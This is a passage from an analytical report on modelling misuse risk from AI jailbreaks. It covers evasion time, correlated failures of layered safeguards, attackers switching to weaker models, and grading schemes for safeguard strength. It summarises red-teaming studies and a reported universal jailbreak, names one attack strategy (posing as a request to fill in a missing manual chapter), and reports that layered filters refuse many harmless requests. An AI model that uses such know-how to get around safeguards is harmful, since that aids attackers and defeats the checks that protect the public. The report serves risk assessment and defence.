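| One-off cost of 7 hours | $97.6 million | $87.6 million |
| One-off cost of 60 days | $39.3 million | $29.3 million |
| Half a day per request | $28.5 million | $18.5 million |
| One-off cost of 227 days | $11.3 million | $1.3 million |

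The last row meets the 1.5% target, which applies only to the harm that AI adds. This takes a one-off delay of 227 days instead of 252, because some attackers now do better without the AI well before the jailbreak would have saved them time overall. A delay of about 1.6 days per request would have the same effect. At 1.8 days per request, the AI route is as slow as the no-AI route, so the service helps no attacker. A one-off delay can't achieve this, because a sufficiently patient attacker always gains from accepting it.

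This floor is the risk that would exist even if nobody had built the model, whereas the exposure scalar's leakage term covers only AI-enabled harm. The floor also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have given attackers something new, but the same output today would not help them because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

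Hong and colleagues' trial is a rare attempt to measure how far apart the two success curves are. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025 whose safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recorded when each person finished each task, which gives measured versions of p_none and p_pre.

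The curves were close together. Four of the 77 people who had AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who didn't (6.6%). With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated an increase of about 1.4-fold for a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

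If AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed in a given time, instead of ten times as in the example, a much weaker safeguard would cancel the advantage. At 5 requests a day, it would need to add only about 40 minutes of evasion per request. In cell culture, the task with the clearest benefit, people with AI finished about six days earlier. That is at most 24 hours of laboratory work, so a safeguard that added 7 hours of work would have used up more than a quarter of the gain. However, participants worked on several tasks at once, so the six days is only a rough measure of the time saved.

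The trial is weak evidence about the AI models of late 2026, which are much more capable. It does show that the significance of time spent evading safeguards depends on how much time the AI saves the attacker. Seven hours is substantial if the AI saves three days, but trivial if it saves a year.

### What expert hours imply about novices

The red-teamers who produce these measurements are usually far better at jailbreaking than the attackers in the risk model. Clymer and colleagues choose skilled red-teamers deliberately. If every red-teamer is more skilled than a typical novice, the measured time should be a lower bound on what a novice needs, and the estimated risk will err on the high side. Other features of their test also bias the risk estimate upward. Red-teamers can fulfil the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, and they learn the score of each answer they submit, whereas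 real novices need the answers in a useful order and may not recognise a wrong one.

However, the lower bound applies to finding a jailbreak, and many attackers will copy one instead. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from the effort needed to turn it into a working attack. An expert's discovery time is mainly relevant to the first score. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking. In the invented example, if one trainer spends 60 days finding a method and each trainee spends a day learning it, 98% of the risk from the trainees remains.

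Clymer and colleagues try to account for copying by attackers by letting red-teamers search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets throughout the deployment. The measured times should then include some very short ones. Analysts must keep that spread, rather than average the times, when they calculate the risk. Suppose half of all attackers get a jailbreak immediately and the other half take 120 days. The average time is 60 days, but 57% of the risk remains, whereas 37% would remain if every attacker took 60 days.

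There is little direct evidence on novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices answer difficult biology questions with or without AI help. Of those with AI, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty overcoming the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered misuse in realistic situations.

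That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers looked for complaints in participants' written responses and did not record how long anyone spent on evasion. The questions came from test sets of biological knowledge, and a provider might allow many of them. Some of the participants had experience in prompt engineering or evaluating AI models. The models were from 2025, before companies introduced the stronger filters they now run. The study supports a value of *E* close to zero for such questions at that time, but it can't show how a novice would fare against a model that takes an expert 7 hours to break.

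### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They acknowledge that some are false but argue that analysts can make all of them conservative. Some of the assumptions are harder to make conservative than this suggests.

The model assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed and spread evenly, and that AI affects risk only by changing how much time success takes. In the cyber models of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI can also change the number of attackers, how often they attack and how much harm each success does. Raising *a* to allow for newcomers doesn't solve the problem, because the uplift model uses the same *a* for the world without AI. The analyst needs a separate number of attempts for each world. Suppose an AI service doubles the attempts in the example from 10 to 20, but its safeguards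 are so good that everyone ends up working without it. The harm rises from $10 million to $20 million a year, but with *a* set to 20 in both worlds, the calculated uplift is zero.

Another assumption is that attempts are independent, but shared jailbreaks make them correlated. Expected harm is a sum over attempts, so correlation alone doesn't change the yearly average as long as each attacker's evasion time already reflects the sharing. But correlation makes bad years worse, because many attackers succeed after the same leak.

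The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unprotected AI model, and that they want a fixed number each day. A real attacker who had to spend half a day on evasion for each request would drop the less useful ones. If only one of the five daily requests needed a jailbreak and the attacker could find the other answers elsewhere without losing time, the project would take 1.5 times as long instead of 3.5, and 67% of the risk would remain instead of 29%. An attacker who uses automated agents to write and test malicious code may instead benefit from thousands of requests a day, and a single jailbreak could then speed up the whole project.

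The remaining assumption is that success takes at least two weeks of work, so the model applies only to slow projects. It fits building a pathogen much better than cybercrime, where one intrusion in Anthropic's misuse report took about three hours.

Safeguards that slow attackers down are least effective against harms that need only a few requests. If three answers are enough and evasion takes an extra half a day per request, the attacker is delayed by only 1.5 days, and 98% of the risk remains. The same safeguard left 29% of the risk when the attacker needed help every day. Monitoring is also weakest against short projects, so a developer can't rely on it to remove the remaining risk.

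Clymer and colleagues accept that their safety case is hard to justify for such harms. If there are many possible routes, they suggest testing a task that is especially easy or close to innocent use, because users who can't jailbreak the model for that task probably can't do so for the others. They leave open how to handle harms that unfold too fast for the developer to respond.

### A sudden universal jailbreak

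If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, evading the safeguards can suddenly take far less effort than it did in tests before release. Clymer and colleagues simulated this worst case to see how much time a developer would have to respond. In each run, novices begin their projects at random times, and on a chosen day the safeguards stop working completely. An attacker partway through a project keeps their progress and continues at the speed of someone with an unprotected model. Averaging many runs gives the yearly rate of harm on each day.

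With the example values, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold. The hypothetical developer commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within one month, so it would act in time. The three-month figure comes from assumed inputs and does not describe any real service. The printed pseudo-code overstates the risk because it adds an attacker's earlier progress to a total that already includes it, so anyone reusing the method should check the code.

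The delay depends mainly on how soon an unhindered attacker could succeed. In the invented example where evasion adds a one-off 252 days, the same collapse raises the risk from 1.5% of the unprotected level to about 17% after 10 working days and 31% after 21, roughly a month. The risk rises almost immediately because the example's success curve starts rising on the first day. If nobody could succeed with less than 60 days of unhindered work, the risk would barely move for nearly three months. Experts estimating the success curve therefore need to pay particular attention to its early part, even if very few attempts succeed that quickly.

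The simulation assumes that the release of a jailbreak does not change how many attempts begin or when. But *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* suggests that attackers may hold back working jailbreaks until more capable models come out. They would then have already done the work of evading safeguards, and many attempts could begin soon after a launch. In that case, risk would rise faster than in the simulation.

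The one-month limit also starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, and it may be slow to notice. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, with screenshots of dangerous answers about a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

A company can withdraw a leading model well within a month once someone decides to restrict access. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the order to an alleged jailbreak for a narrow set of cyber tasks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately, and the company suspended both models for all users because it could not verify nationality in real time. It restored access on July 1, 19 days later. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable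 5. Because a government order forced the suspension, the episode is not evidence that a developer would withdraw a model based on its own risk estimate.

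## Combining safeguards when failures are shared and attackers can switch models

An AI service usually runs several safeguards at once, and attackers can choose among several services. Estimating the remaining risk therefore means combining many failure probabilities. Multiplying them gives the right answer only if the failures are independent.

### Two filters

Suppose an attack has to get past two filters, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. The general formula is

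P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.3, the combined miss rate is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% expected if the misses were independent. With a correlation of 1, the filters miss exactly the same attacks, so 10% get through and the second filter adds no protection.

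Filters can have correlated misses without sharing a design flaw, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose each filter misses 59% of the hardest tenth of attacks and 4.5% of the rest. Each still misses about 10% overall, and their misses are independent within each group, but 3.7% of attacks get past both. A third filter of the same kind would lower this to 2.1%, whereas independence would predict 0.1%. An attacker who worked out which requests were hard to recognise, and sent only those, would get past two filters 35% of the time. (All these rates are invented.)

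### Measurements of layered safeguards

Developers increasingly layer their safeguards, but attackers still succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Two 2026 studies measured whether such layers fail together.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's next action, such as deleting a database, and block it if it is dangerous. One safeguard was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were AI models acting as judges. Two Claude models each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time. They both missed 5.2% of the actions, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The pattern list missed 13.4%, but the list and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence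 predicts.

Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

By this measure, the two judges are worth about 1.3 layers, and the pattern list plus a judge is worth about 2. Using judges from different companies helped little; pairs that included a DeepSeek model were worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

Improving one layer may not improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the pattern list, the list's misses fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Miss rates also depend on how human reviewers handle uncertain cases. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers stop all of those actions and 9.8% if they stop none.

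Nobody tried to beat the layers in Yang's test, and an attacker who knew the text patterns could avoid them. The pattern list also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set of cases it was not designed for. The test shows that patterns and AI judges tend to make different mistakes, but not that the combination would be twice as hard for an attacker to beat.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did attack the layers. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, and used an automated search to find jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests. They ran the search three times. Without the safeguards, it succeeded on 74% of requests. One safeguard, a separate AI model that classifies requests and answers, cut this to 3% by itself. The other six did little individually, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested those six as a group:

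| Method | Attack success rate for the six weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six separate success rates (calculated from the measurements) | 14% |
| Count the requests on which the search beat every safeguard separately | 47% |
| Attack all six running together | 57% |
| Attack the best of the six alone | 65% |

Multiplying the separate attack success rates badly understates the risk here because each rate already includes the model's own refusals. A filter that did nothing would leave the attack success rate at 74%. Three such filters would also leave it at 74%, but multiplying their rates would give 41%.

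Even the 47% was too optimistic, probably in part because of chance. Two runs of the same search against the unprotected model correlated at only 0.62, so the search could easily fail on a request in one of six runs. That failure would then be counted as a success for the safeguards. Measuring what attackers would face requires attacking the complete service.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that differences in how easily the model complied with each request explained 71% of the association between the six safeguards. They could not show that any pair shared a weakness beyond this. Their results also depended on the attack. A second type of search, with about a thirtieth of the budget, got past the strongest safeguard on 19% of requests, compared with 3% for the first. Both tests used a model far weaker than those of late 2026, so the method is more useful today than the percentages.

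Adding layers causes more of ordinary users' harmless requests to be refused. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one of them refused 60 of 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. Running together, they refused 83.

Layers are more likely to complement each other when they work in different ways. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combined the removal of dangerous training data with circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Compared with data removal alone, the combination better resisted attacks that fill the prompt with examples and attacks that manipulate the model's internal activity, but it improved resistance to retraining slightly at most. A risk model should therefore treat circuit breaking as added protection against the first two kinds of attack but as little or no added protection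 against retraining.

### One flaw in a thousand deployments

Failures can also be shared across products. Many businesses may build products on the same AI model, and those products share its refusal training and often the provider's filters. Suppose there are 1,000 such deployments, each with a 1% chance per year of a safeguard failure that causes $1 million of harm. The average is 10 failures a year, or $10 million, whether or not the failures are related. The bad years are very different:

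| How the failures are related | Average yearly loss | Loss exceeded at most once in 200 years | Loss exceeded at most once in 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $10 million | $19 million | $22 million |
| A tenth of the risk comes from a shared flaw | $10 million | $18 million | $1 billion |
| All of the risk comes from a shared flaw | $10 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |

If the failures are independent, nearly every year has between 3 and 18 of them. If they all come from one shared flaw, 99 years in 100 have none, and in the other year all 1,000 deployments fail. The middle row is the most deceptive, because its average and its 1-in-200-year loss both look like those of independent failures. Several quiet years would not distinguish it from the first row. (These figures are calculated from invented inputs.)

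An insurer that covered all 1,000 deployments could charge the same average premium in each case but would need very different reserves. Insurers therefore look at loss exceedance curves as well as averages. Mitchell and Silke (2023), in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models in the Insurance Sector*, distinguish aggregate curves, which cover the total loss in a year, from occurrence curves, which cover the largest single event. Analysts who use an occurrence curve must decide whether one jailbreak that works on 1,000 products is one event or 1,000. Counting it as 1,000 events would hide the accumulation the curve is meant to show.

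Averages can also mislead public agencies. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) points out that a measure to limit catastrophic or irreversible losses may be justified even if it barely changes the expected loss.

A shared flaw will not necessarily cause harm in every deployment. Attackers need time to exploit it, and the provider of a hosted model can fix every deployment at once, so the loss depends on how quickly the provider responds, as in Clymer and colleagues' simulated collapse. Using several providers reduces the risk of a shared failure but may not eliminate it, because Timm and colleagues found that some jailbreak components worked broadly across models, while others depended on the model and the type of request.

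### Attackers who choose their targets

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers needed catastrophe models for terrorism that accounted for this kind of choice. *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk* (Major, 2002) identified human intelligence and intent as what distinguishes terrorism from other catastrophe risks. Insurance Journal (2002) reported Major's point that terrorists change their targets in response to defences, unlike a storm, which does not change course when someone builds a seawall.

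Woo, in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, makes a similar comparison with earthquakes. The ground does not shake hardest under the weakest building, but terrorists may be most likely to attack the most vulnerable target. Woo designed the terrorism model of RMS, a company that builds catastrophe models, and the paper shows how to spread attacks across possible targets. Experts first rank cities and types of target by their attractiveness to terrorists. Woo then assumes that attackers randomise their choices so that they lose little wherever the defender adds security. The result is

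P(target) ∝ U^(λ − 1)

*U* is the target's attractiveness, and λ describes how quickly extra security loses its effect at more attractive targets. If λ were 1.5, an invented value, a target 100 times as attractive as another would face only 10 times as many attacks, because defenders already guard it well.

RMS calls the switch to a softer target "target substitution". For example, according to RMS (2020), the four terrorists behind the London bombings of July 7, 2005, attacked public transport, which had minimal security, rather than a well-defended target such as a government building.

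In the version of the RMS model that LaTourrette and Willis describe, experts estimate the overall chance of an attack separately from its likely location. Making an attack on one target less likely therefore raises the share of every other target. Suppose ten targets are equally likely to be attacked, and a new fence halves the weight of one. Its share falls from 10% to 5.3%, and each of the others rises to 10.5%. An analyst who doesn't also lower the overall chance of an attack is assuming that anyone the fence deters will attack another target instead.

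LaTourrette and Willis used the model to study a US rule on travel documents at land borders. They looked at total risk across thousands of scenarios because a measure judged by a single scenario might look successful when the risk had been "transferred but not reduced". They could not estimate how much the rule would reduce the total, so they calculated how much it would have to reduce terrorism risk to be worth its cost. At the model's standard threat level, the answer was 7 to 13%.

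These models are weak evidence for any particular rate of substitution. The RMS model had a security setting for individual targets, but LaTourrette and Willis reported that it was "largely unutilized" because the necessary information was unavailable. Mitchell and Silke reviewed three commercial terrorism models and found that they rely on expert opinion and on records of attacks that mostly succeeded to some degree. Outsiders rarely know how many plots the authorities stopped, so the records provide little evidence about which defences work. Mitchell and Silke also found little academic research on how well the models perform.

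Experience with drug smuggling offers some support for this. In RAND testimony to Congress in 2008, Willis said it suggested that border surveillance was more likely to change where people crossed than to stop them trying. Willis concluded that analysts should judge security measures as a portfolio, because the benefits of one measure cannot be assessed in isolation.

### Two AI models with different defences

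FAR.AI applies the same reasoning to AI in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. The attacker may eventually give up, settle for something less harmful or attract attention, but may also find a model that is easy to break. The market's security therefore depends greatly on the weakest capable model that attackers can reach. FAR.AI found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold, which gives attackers a reason to switch. But it did not study attackers' behavior, so its results do not show how many would switch.

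The uplift model's example can show what switching would do. As before, the time attackers will spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 working days. Model A takes 60 days to jailbreak and Model B takes 5. Each attacker knows both costs and chooses the model that gives the better chance of success in the time available. If *q* is the speed of progress with Model B relative to Model A, the harm is

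R = q × exp(−E_B/60) + (1 − q) × exp(−t*/60), where t* = (E_A − q × E_B) / (1 − q)

*R* is a share of the harm that an unprotected Model A would cause. E_A and E_B are the number of days it takes to evade the safeguards on Models A and B, and t* is the time beyond which an attacker does better with Model A. If the models are equally capable, no attacker prefers Model A, and only the first term remains. The formula assumes that E_A is at least as large as E_B and that success is rare. It leaves out attackers who would do better without AI. All the inputs are invented.

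| Capability of Model B | Starting point: A takes 60 days, B takes 5 | Raise A to 120 days | Raise B to 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Half the speed of A | 53% | 47% | 37% |
| A tenth of the speed of A | 39% | 19% | 37% |

When the models are equally capable, doubling the effort needed to evade Model A's stronger safeguards doesn't reduce harm, because no attacker was using that model. Bringing Model B's weaker safeguards up to the same level cuts the harm by more than half. When Model B is only a tenth as fast as Model A, patient attackers still prefer Model A, so strengthening its safeguards halves the harm, while strengthening Model B's barely reduces it.

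The middle row shows both effects. Increasing the time needed to get past Model A's safeguards to 120 days makes Model B the better choice for attackers who have between 115 and 235 days. They switch, but make slower progress with Model B, so some of the risk disappears and the rest shifts to Model B.

How much a company can reduce harm alone therefore depends on the capability gap between the models. However strong Model A's safeguards become, attackers who switch to Model B can still cause 46% of the harm if it is half as fast as Model A, and 9% if it is a tenth as fast. Both figures exceed the 1.5% target derived from Anterola and colleagues' estimates.

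The terrorism literature includes the same condition. According to a Casualty Actuarial Society (2013) presentation, attackers tend to choose the target with worse security if two targets are *equally attractive*. RMS likewise describes terrorists as trying to maximise the loss they inflict relative to the cost of the operation. An attacker may still prefer an AI model that is harder to break if it is much more useful.

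Open-weight models are often the easiest alternative, though the best still trail the leading closed models by some months. Safeguards on a closed model therefore reduce total risk most for capabilities that open-weight models do not yet have. As the gap closes, the calculation moves from the bottom row of the table towards the top, even if nobody weakens a safeguard.

### Attackers who don't switch

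Some attackers will use only one model because they know of no other, can pay for only one or have a stolen account for only one. Suppose the two models are equally capable and a quarter of attackers use only Model A. Increasing the time needed to evade its safeguards from 60 to 120 days then lowers total harm from 78% to 72% of the unprotected level. Harm from the attackers who use only Model A falls by 63%, so applying that figure to the whole market would greatly overstate the benefit.

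Stronger safeguards on Model A could also prompt some of these attackers to switch to Model B. If more than about 30% of them switched because Model A had become too difficult, total harm would rise. This is possible because they had been using the harder model out of habit or ignorance. A fall in misuse on one service is therefore poor evidence of a fall overall, although the example does not show that such switching is likely.

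Switching models can also make detection harder. If an attacker tries several services, each company may see only a few of the failed requests and have no access to the evidence the others have collected. Sharing information about banned users would let companies combine this evidence, but a user banned by mistake at one company could then lose access to others.

### A modifier for each model or for the whole market

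An analyst can give each AI model its own vulnerability modifier or calculate a single one for the market. In the example, Model A's own modifier is 37%, the share of harm that would remain if it were the only model available. But adding Model A to a market that already contains Model B changes the total by much less:

| Capability of Model B | Harm with B alone | Harm with both models | Harm added by A |
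|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A | 92% | 92% | 0 percentage points |
| Half the speed of A | 46% | 53% | 7 percentage points |
| A tenth of the speed of A | 9% | 39% | 30 percentage points |

For a given set of attackers, the 37% depends only on Model A and its safeguards. The harm Model A adds also depends on which competing models attackers could use instead. Adding up separate estimates for every company would be wrong as well, because it would count some attackers more than once.

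But added harm is a poor basis for deciding responsibility. If ten companies offered equally capable models that each took 5 days to jailbreak, withdrawing any one would not reduce the harm. Every company could correctly say that its model added no harm, even though the ten models together left 92% of the harm in place.

A market-wide modifier avoids this problem but doesn't show which safeguard needs work. It can also change even when existing safeguards stay the same. If every model on the market took 60 days to jailbreak, releasing an equally capable one that took 5 days would raise the harm from 37% to 92%, assuming all attackers could switch to it.

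In practice, the analyst should record a separate vulnerability curve for each model, then calculate the market total from those curves, each model's capability and an explicit assumption about how often attackers switch models. Since the switching rate hasn't been measured, the analyst should show results for no switching, complete switching and an intermediate rate. An insurer covering one company's liability needs to estimate that company's share of the attacks and may benefit when attackers move to a competitor, but a government agency estimating public harm has to count attacks made with any of the models.

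## Grading safeguards on a common scale

Hazus sorts houses into four design levels and gives each level its own damage curve, so a catastrophe modeller doesn't need a separate curve for every house. A similar set of grades for AI safeguards would let an insurer, a regulator or a business customer look up a model's protection without repeating the red-team tests. Several organisations already publish scores or rankings, but a grade is useful in a risk estimate only if it means the same thing for every model and corresponds to a known amount of risk.

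### What a grade has to specify

A safeguard that stops a casual user may not stop a professional, so graders should state which attacker a grade refers to. In FAR.AI's test of Grok 4.5, for example, the jailbreaks an experienced red-teamer put together were universal far more often than random ones.

Scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the same test. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reports a "Resilience Gap", the rise in a model's rate of unsafe answers when testers wrap the same requests in jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives an average gap of 7.6 percentage points, while version 0.5 of the benchmark gave 19.8. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this drop as an improvement, because the models, requests, attacks and automated judge all changed between versions.

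Each type of harm needs its own grade. The red-teamer's jailbreaks included ten that were universal in biology for Grok 4.3 but none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Timm and colleagues found about as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. An overall score would have hidden either the improvement in biology or the lack of one elsewhere.

Combining different qualities in one score causes a similar problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would come top. But if refusals counted for two thirds of the score, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones would score 80%, and so would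 a model that refuses 75% and answers 90%. The second model would give harmful help two and a half times as often. A risk modeller therefore needs the two parts separately, though a customer choosing a chatbot may want the combined score.

Graders should also record which safeguards were running, because SecureBio found that one early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused everything with the biological filters on and almost nothing with them off.

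Finally, a grade needs a margin of error. Maple and colleagues tested 24 requests per type of harm. If a model gave unsafe answers to 2 of the 24, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. That range accounts for chance in the choice of requests but not for mistakes by the judge. Maple and colleagues therefore decided not to publish each model's results by type of harm until they can attach margins of error. This is the right decision, but it leaves modellers without the numbers they most need.

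### Rankings and ratios

Calculating risk requires knowing how much harder one model is to break than another, and how much harm the difference prevents. A ranking shows only which model is harder to break. On an ideal scale, twice the score would mean half the risk, but no published scale works that way.

Even if evasion time were measured perfectly, doubling it wouldn't necessarily halve the risk. In the uplift model's invented example, where attackers will spend 60 working days on average, doubling a one-off delay from 7 hours to 14 lowers the remaining risk from 99% to 97%, while doubling it from 60 days to 120 lowers the risk from 37% to 14%. Each extra 42 days halves the risk in this example, whatever the starting point. If the safeguard instead slows every request, the remaining risk is roughly 1 divided by the factor by which the project slows down, so doubling that factor roughly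 halves the risk. The same number of hours can therefore reduce risk by different amounts, depending on when the attacker has to spend them.

Scores built from fixed weights measure risk less closely. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10. It gives 25% of the weight to the share of companies affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to flexibility across subjects and 30% to how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that worked on every model and subject but never produced a dangerous answer would score 7. One that produced extremely dangerous answers, but only on one company's model out of five, one model out of ten and a fifth of the subjects, would score 4.25. 0DIN designed the score to rank jailbreaks simply and consistently, and it may do that well enough to help decide which reports to read first, but the formula gives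 no basis for using the score as a risk input.

### Safes, software and stolen model weights

Engineers in other fields have long rated protection by the effort needed to defeat it. UL 687, an American standard for burglary-resistant safes, measures this effort in minutes. Testers who know how the safe is built attack it with a specified set of tools, and only the time they spend working on it counts. A TL-15 safe has to resist hand tools, drills and similar equipment for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe has to resist a somewhat larger set for 30. Ratings that begin with TR add cutting torches, and those that begin with TX add explosives. The label states both the attacker's equipment and the time. A TL-30 rating does not cover attacks with a torch, much as FAR.AI's results do not cover attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

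A safe that resists for 30 minutes is useful mainly because an alarm can bring the police within that time. AI safeguards similarly need monitoring to turn a delay into a failed attack. But while every burglar has to spend 30 minutes on each safe, once an attacker finds and posts a universal jailbreak, others can use it in seconds.

The evaluation manual for Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of software and hardware, scores an attack by adding up points for the time it takes and the expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity for access and equipment it requires. An attack that takes a day or less gets 0 points for time, one that takes up to a month gets 4, and one that takes more than six months gets 19. Needing an expert adds 6. If an attack scoring fewer than 10 points succeeds, the product gets no resistance rating.

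On that scale, the two models that AISI broke in 10 minutes and in just over 7 hours would both get 0 points for time. The second would total about 6 points because breaking it took an expert, while the ordinary computer and public access would add nothing. Neither model would earn a rating, although the second took 40 times as long to break. Analysts could still borrow the scheme's practice of counting expertise and inside knowledge as well as hours. They could also follow its supplement for smart cards, which scores the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, and so score an expert's discovery of a jailbreak separately from a novice's use of it.

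RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attacker each could probably stop from stealing a model's weights. The first level corresponds to an amateur with several days and $1,000, the third to ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and the fifth to about a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion. These are the clearest attacker definitions in the three schemes, and risk modellers could match them directly to the attacker tiers in their estimates. But the levels come with lists of recommended security measures, chosen by judgement, rather than a standard test. They also cover only theft of the weights, so a company at the fifth level could still run a chatbot that anyone can jailbreak.

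### FAR.AI's bands

FAR.AI's scale is the closest AI equivalent of the safe ratings. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak and sort the estimates into three bands: Weak (under $500), Moderate ($500 to $5,000) and Strong (over $5,000). They grade each domain separately and define the attacker as someone who has the researchers' tools and tries random combinations of known techniques.

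They also calculated the costs for a less efficient attacker, who skips the quick first check and runs the full test on every candidate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the grades change in all four domains where the search found a universal jailbreak:

| Domain | With the quick check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $307 (Weak) | $3,300 (Moderate) |
| Radiological and nuclear | $393 (Weak) | $2,800 (Moderate) |
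| Explosives | $316 (Weak) | $1,900 (Moderate) |
| Cyber | $581 (Moderate) | $6,200 (Strong) |

Grok 4.5 likewise moves from Weak to Moderate in the same four domains. Every finite estimate in the study therefore rises by one band when the models and their answers stay the same and only the assumption about how economical the attacker is changes.

Timm and colleagues also varied the number of requests in the quick check from 0 to 30. The median cost of breaking Gemini across the five domains ranged from $285 to $3,300, and the median for Grok ranged from $122 to $925. Gemini always cost between 2.3 and 3.6 times as much to break as Grok. The cost also rises roughly in proportion to the number of requests in the final test. It falls when the definition of a universal jailbreak becomes stricter, partly because a stricter threshold takes fewer requests to confirm, although real attackers who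 needed a more reliable jailbreak would presumably have to search for longer.

The models ranked in the same order at every setting, but the order of the domains sometimes changed. Gemini's weakest domain was chemical with the quick check and explosives without it. The tests support a statement such as "Gemini was two to four times as expensive to break as Grok", but not "Gemini costs $393 to break" or "Gemini's safeguards are Weak".

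Another problem with the Strong band is that a model can enter it without anyone knowing what it costs to break. The $14,200 minimum for Claude Fable 5 grows with the number of candidates tested. With a third as many candidates, it would have been about $4,700, too low to show that the model belonged in the Strong band.

### A minimum standard

Alongside the bands, Timm and colleagues propose a pass mark, the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which is enough for some decisions. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed kinds reliably produces operational help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with cyberattacks. The list has 67 components, including 23 basic strategies, such as asking the model to fill in the missing chapter of an invented technical manual,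 and 17 ways of disguising text. Every defence needed to meet the standard is publicly documented and already in use at other companies.

This standard resembles a building code more than the dollar bands do. A code sets a minimum based on methods that builders already know, and regulators raise it as methods improve. FAR.AI says meeting its standard does not make a model secure, but failing it shows that better engineering would have stopped the attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services or use it to decide which models to test most.

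Compliance with the Minimal Standard is harder to verify than compliance with a building code. An inspector can check a foundation's bolts against a drawing, but the standard lists attacks that safeguards must withstand, so someone has to try them. The attack components combine into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks, of which FAR.AI tried 1,000 at random. Even if none had worked, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 300,000 working jailbreaks. A pass therefore means that a low-effort search is unlikely to find a working jailbreak quickly. No law requires developers to meet the standard, so it also has no equivalent of a building inspector.

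### MLCommons' relative grades

Maple and colleagues use five grades and a broader set of harms, from violent crime to defamation. They sent 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then wrapped in jailbreaks from published research and other existing sources. With the jailbreaks, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%.

The top grade, Excellent, requires a rate of 0.1% or less. The other four compare the model's rate with that of a reference model:

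| Grade | Rate of unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate |
| Fair | From one and a half to three times the reference rate |
| Poor | Three times the reference rate or more |

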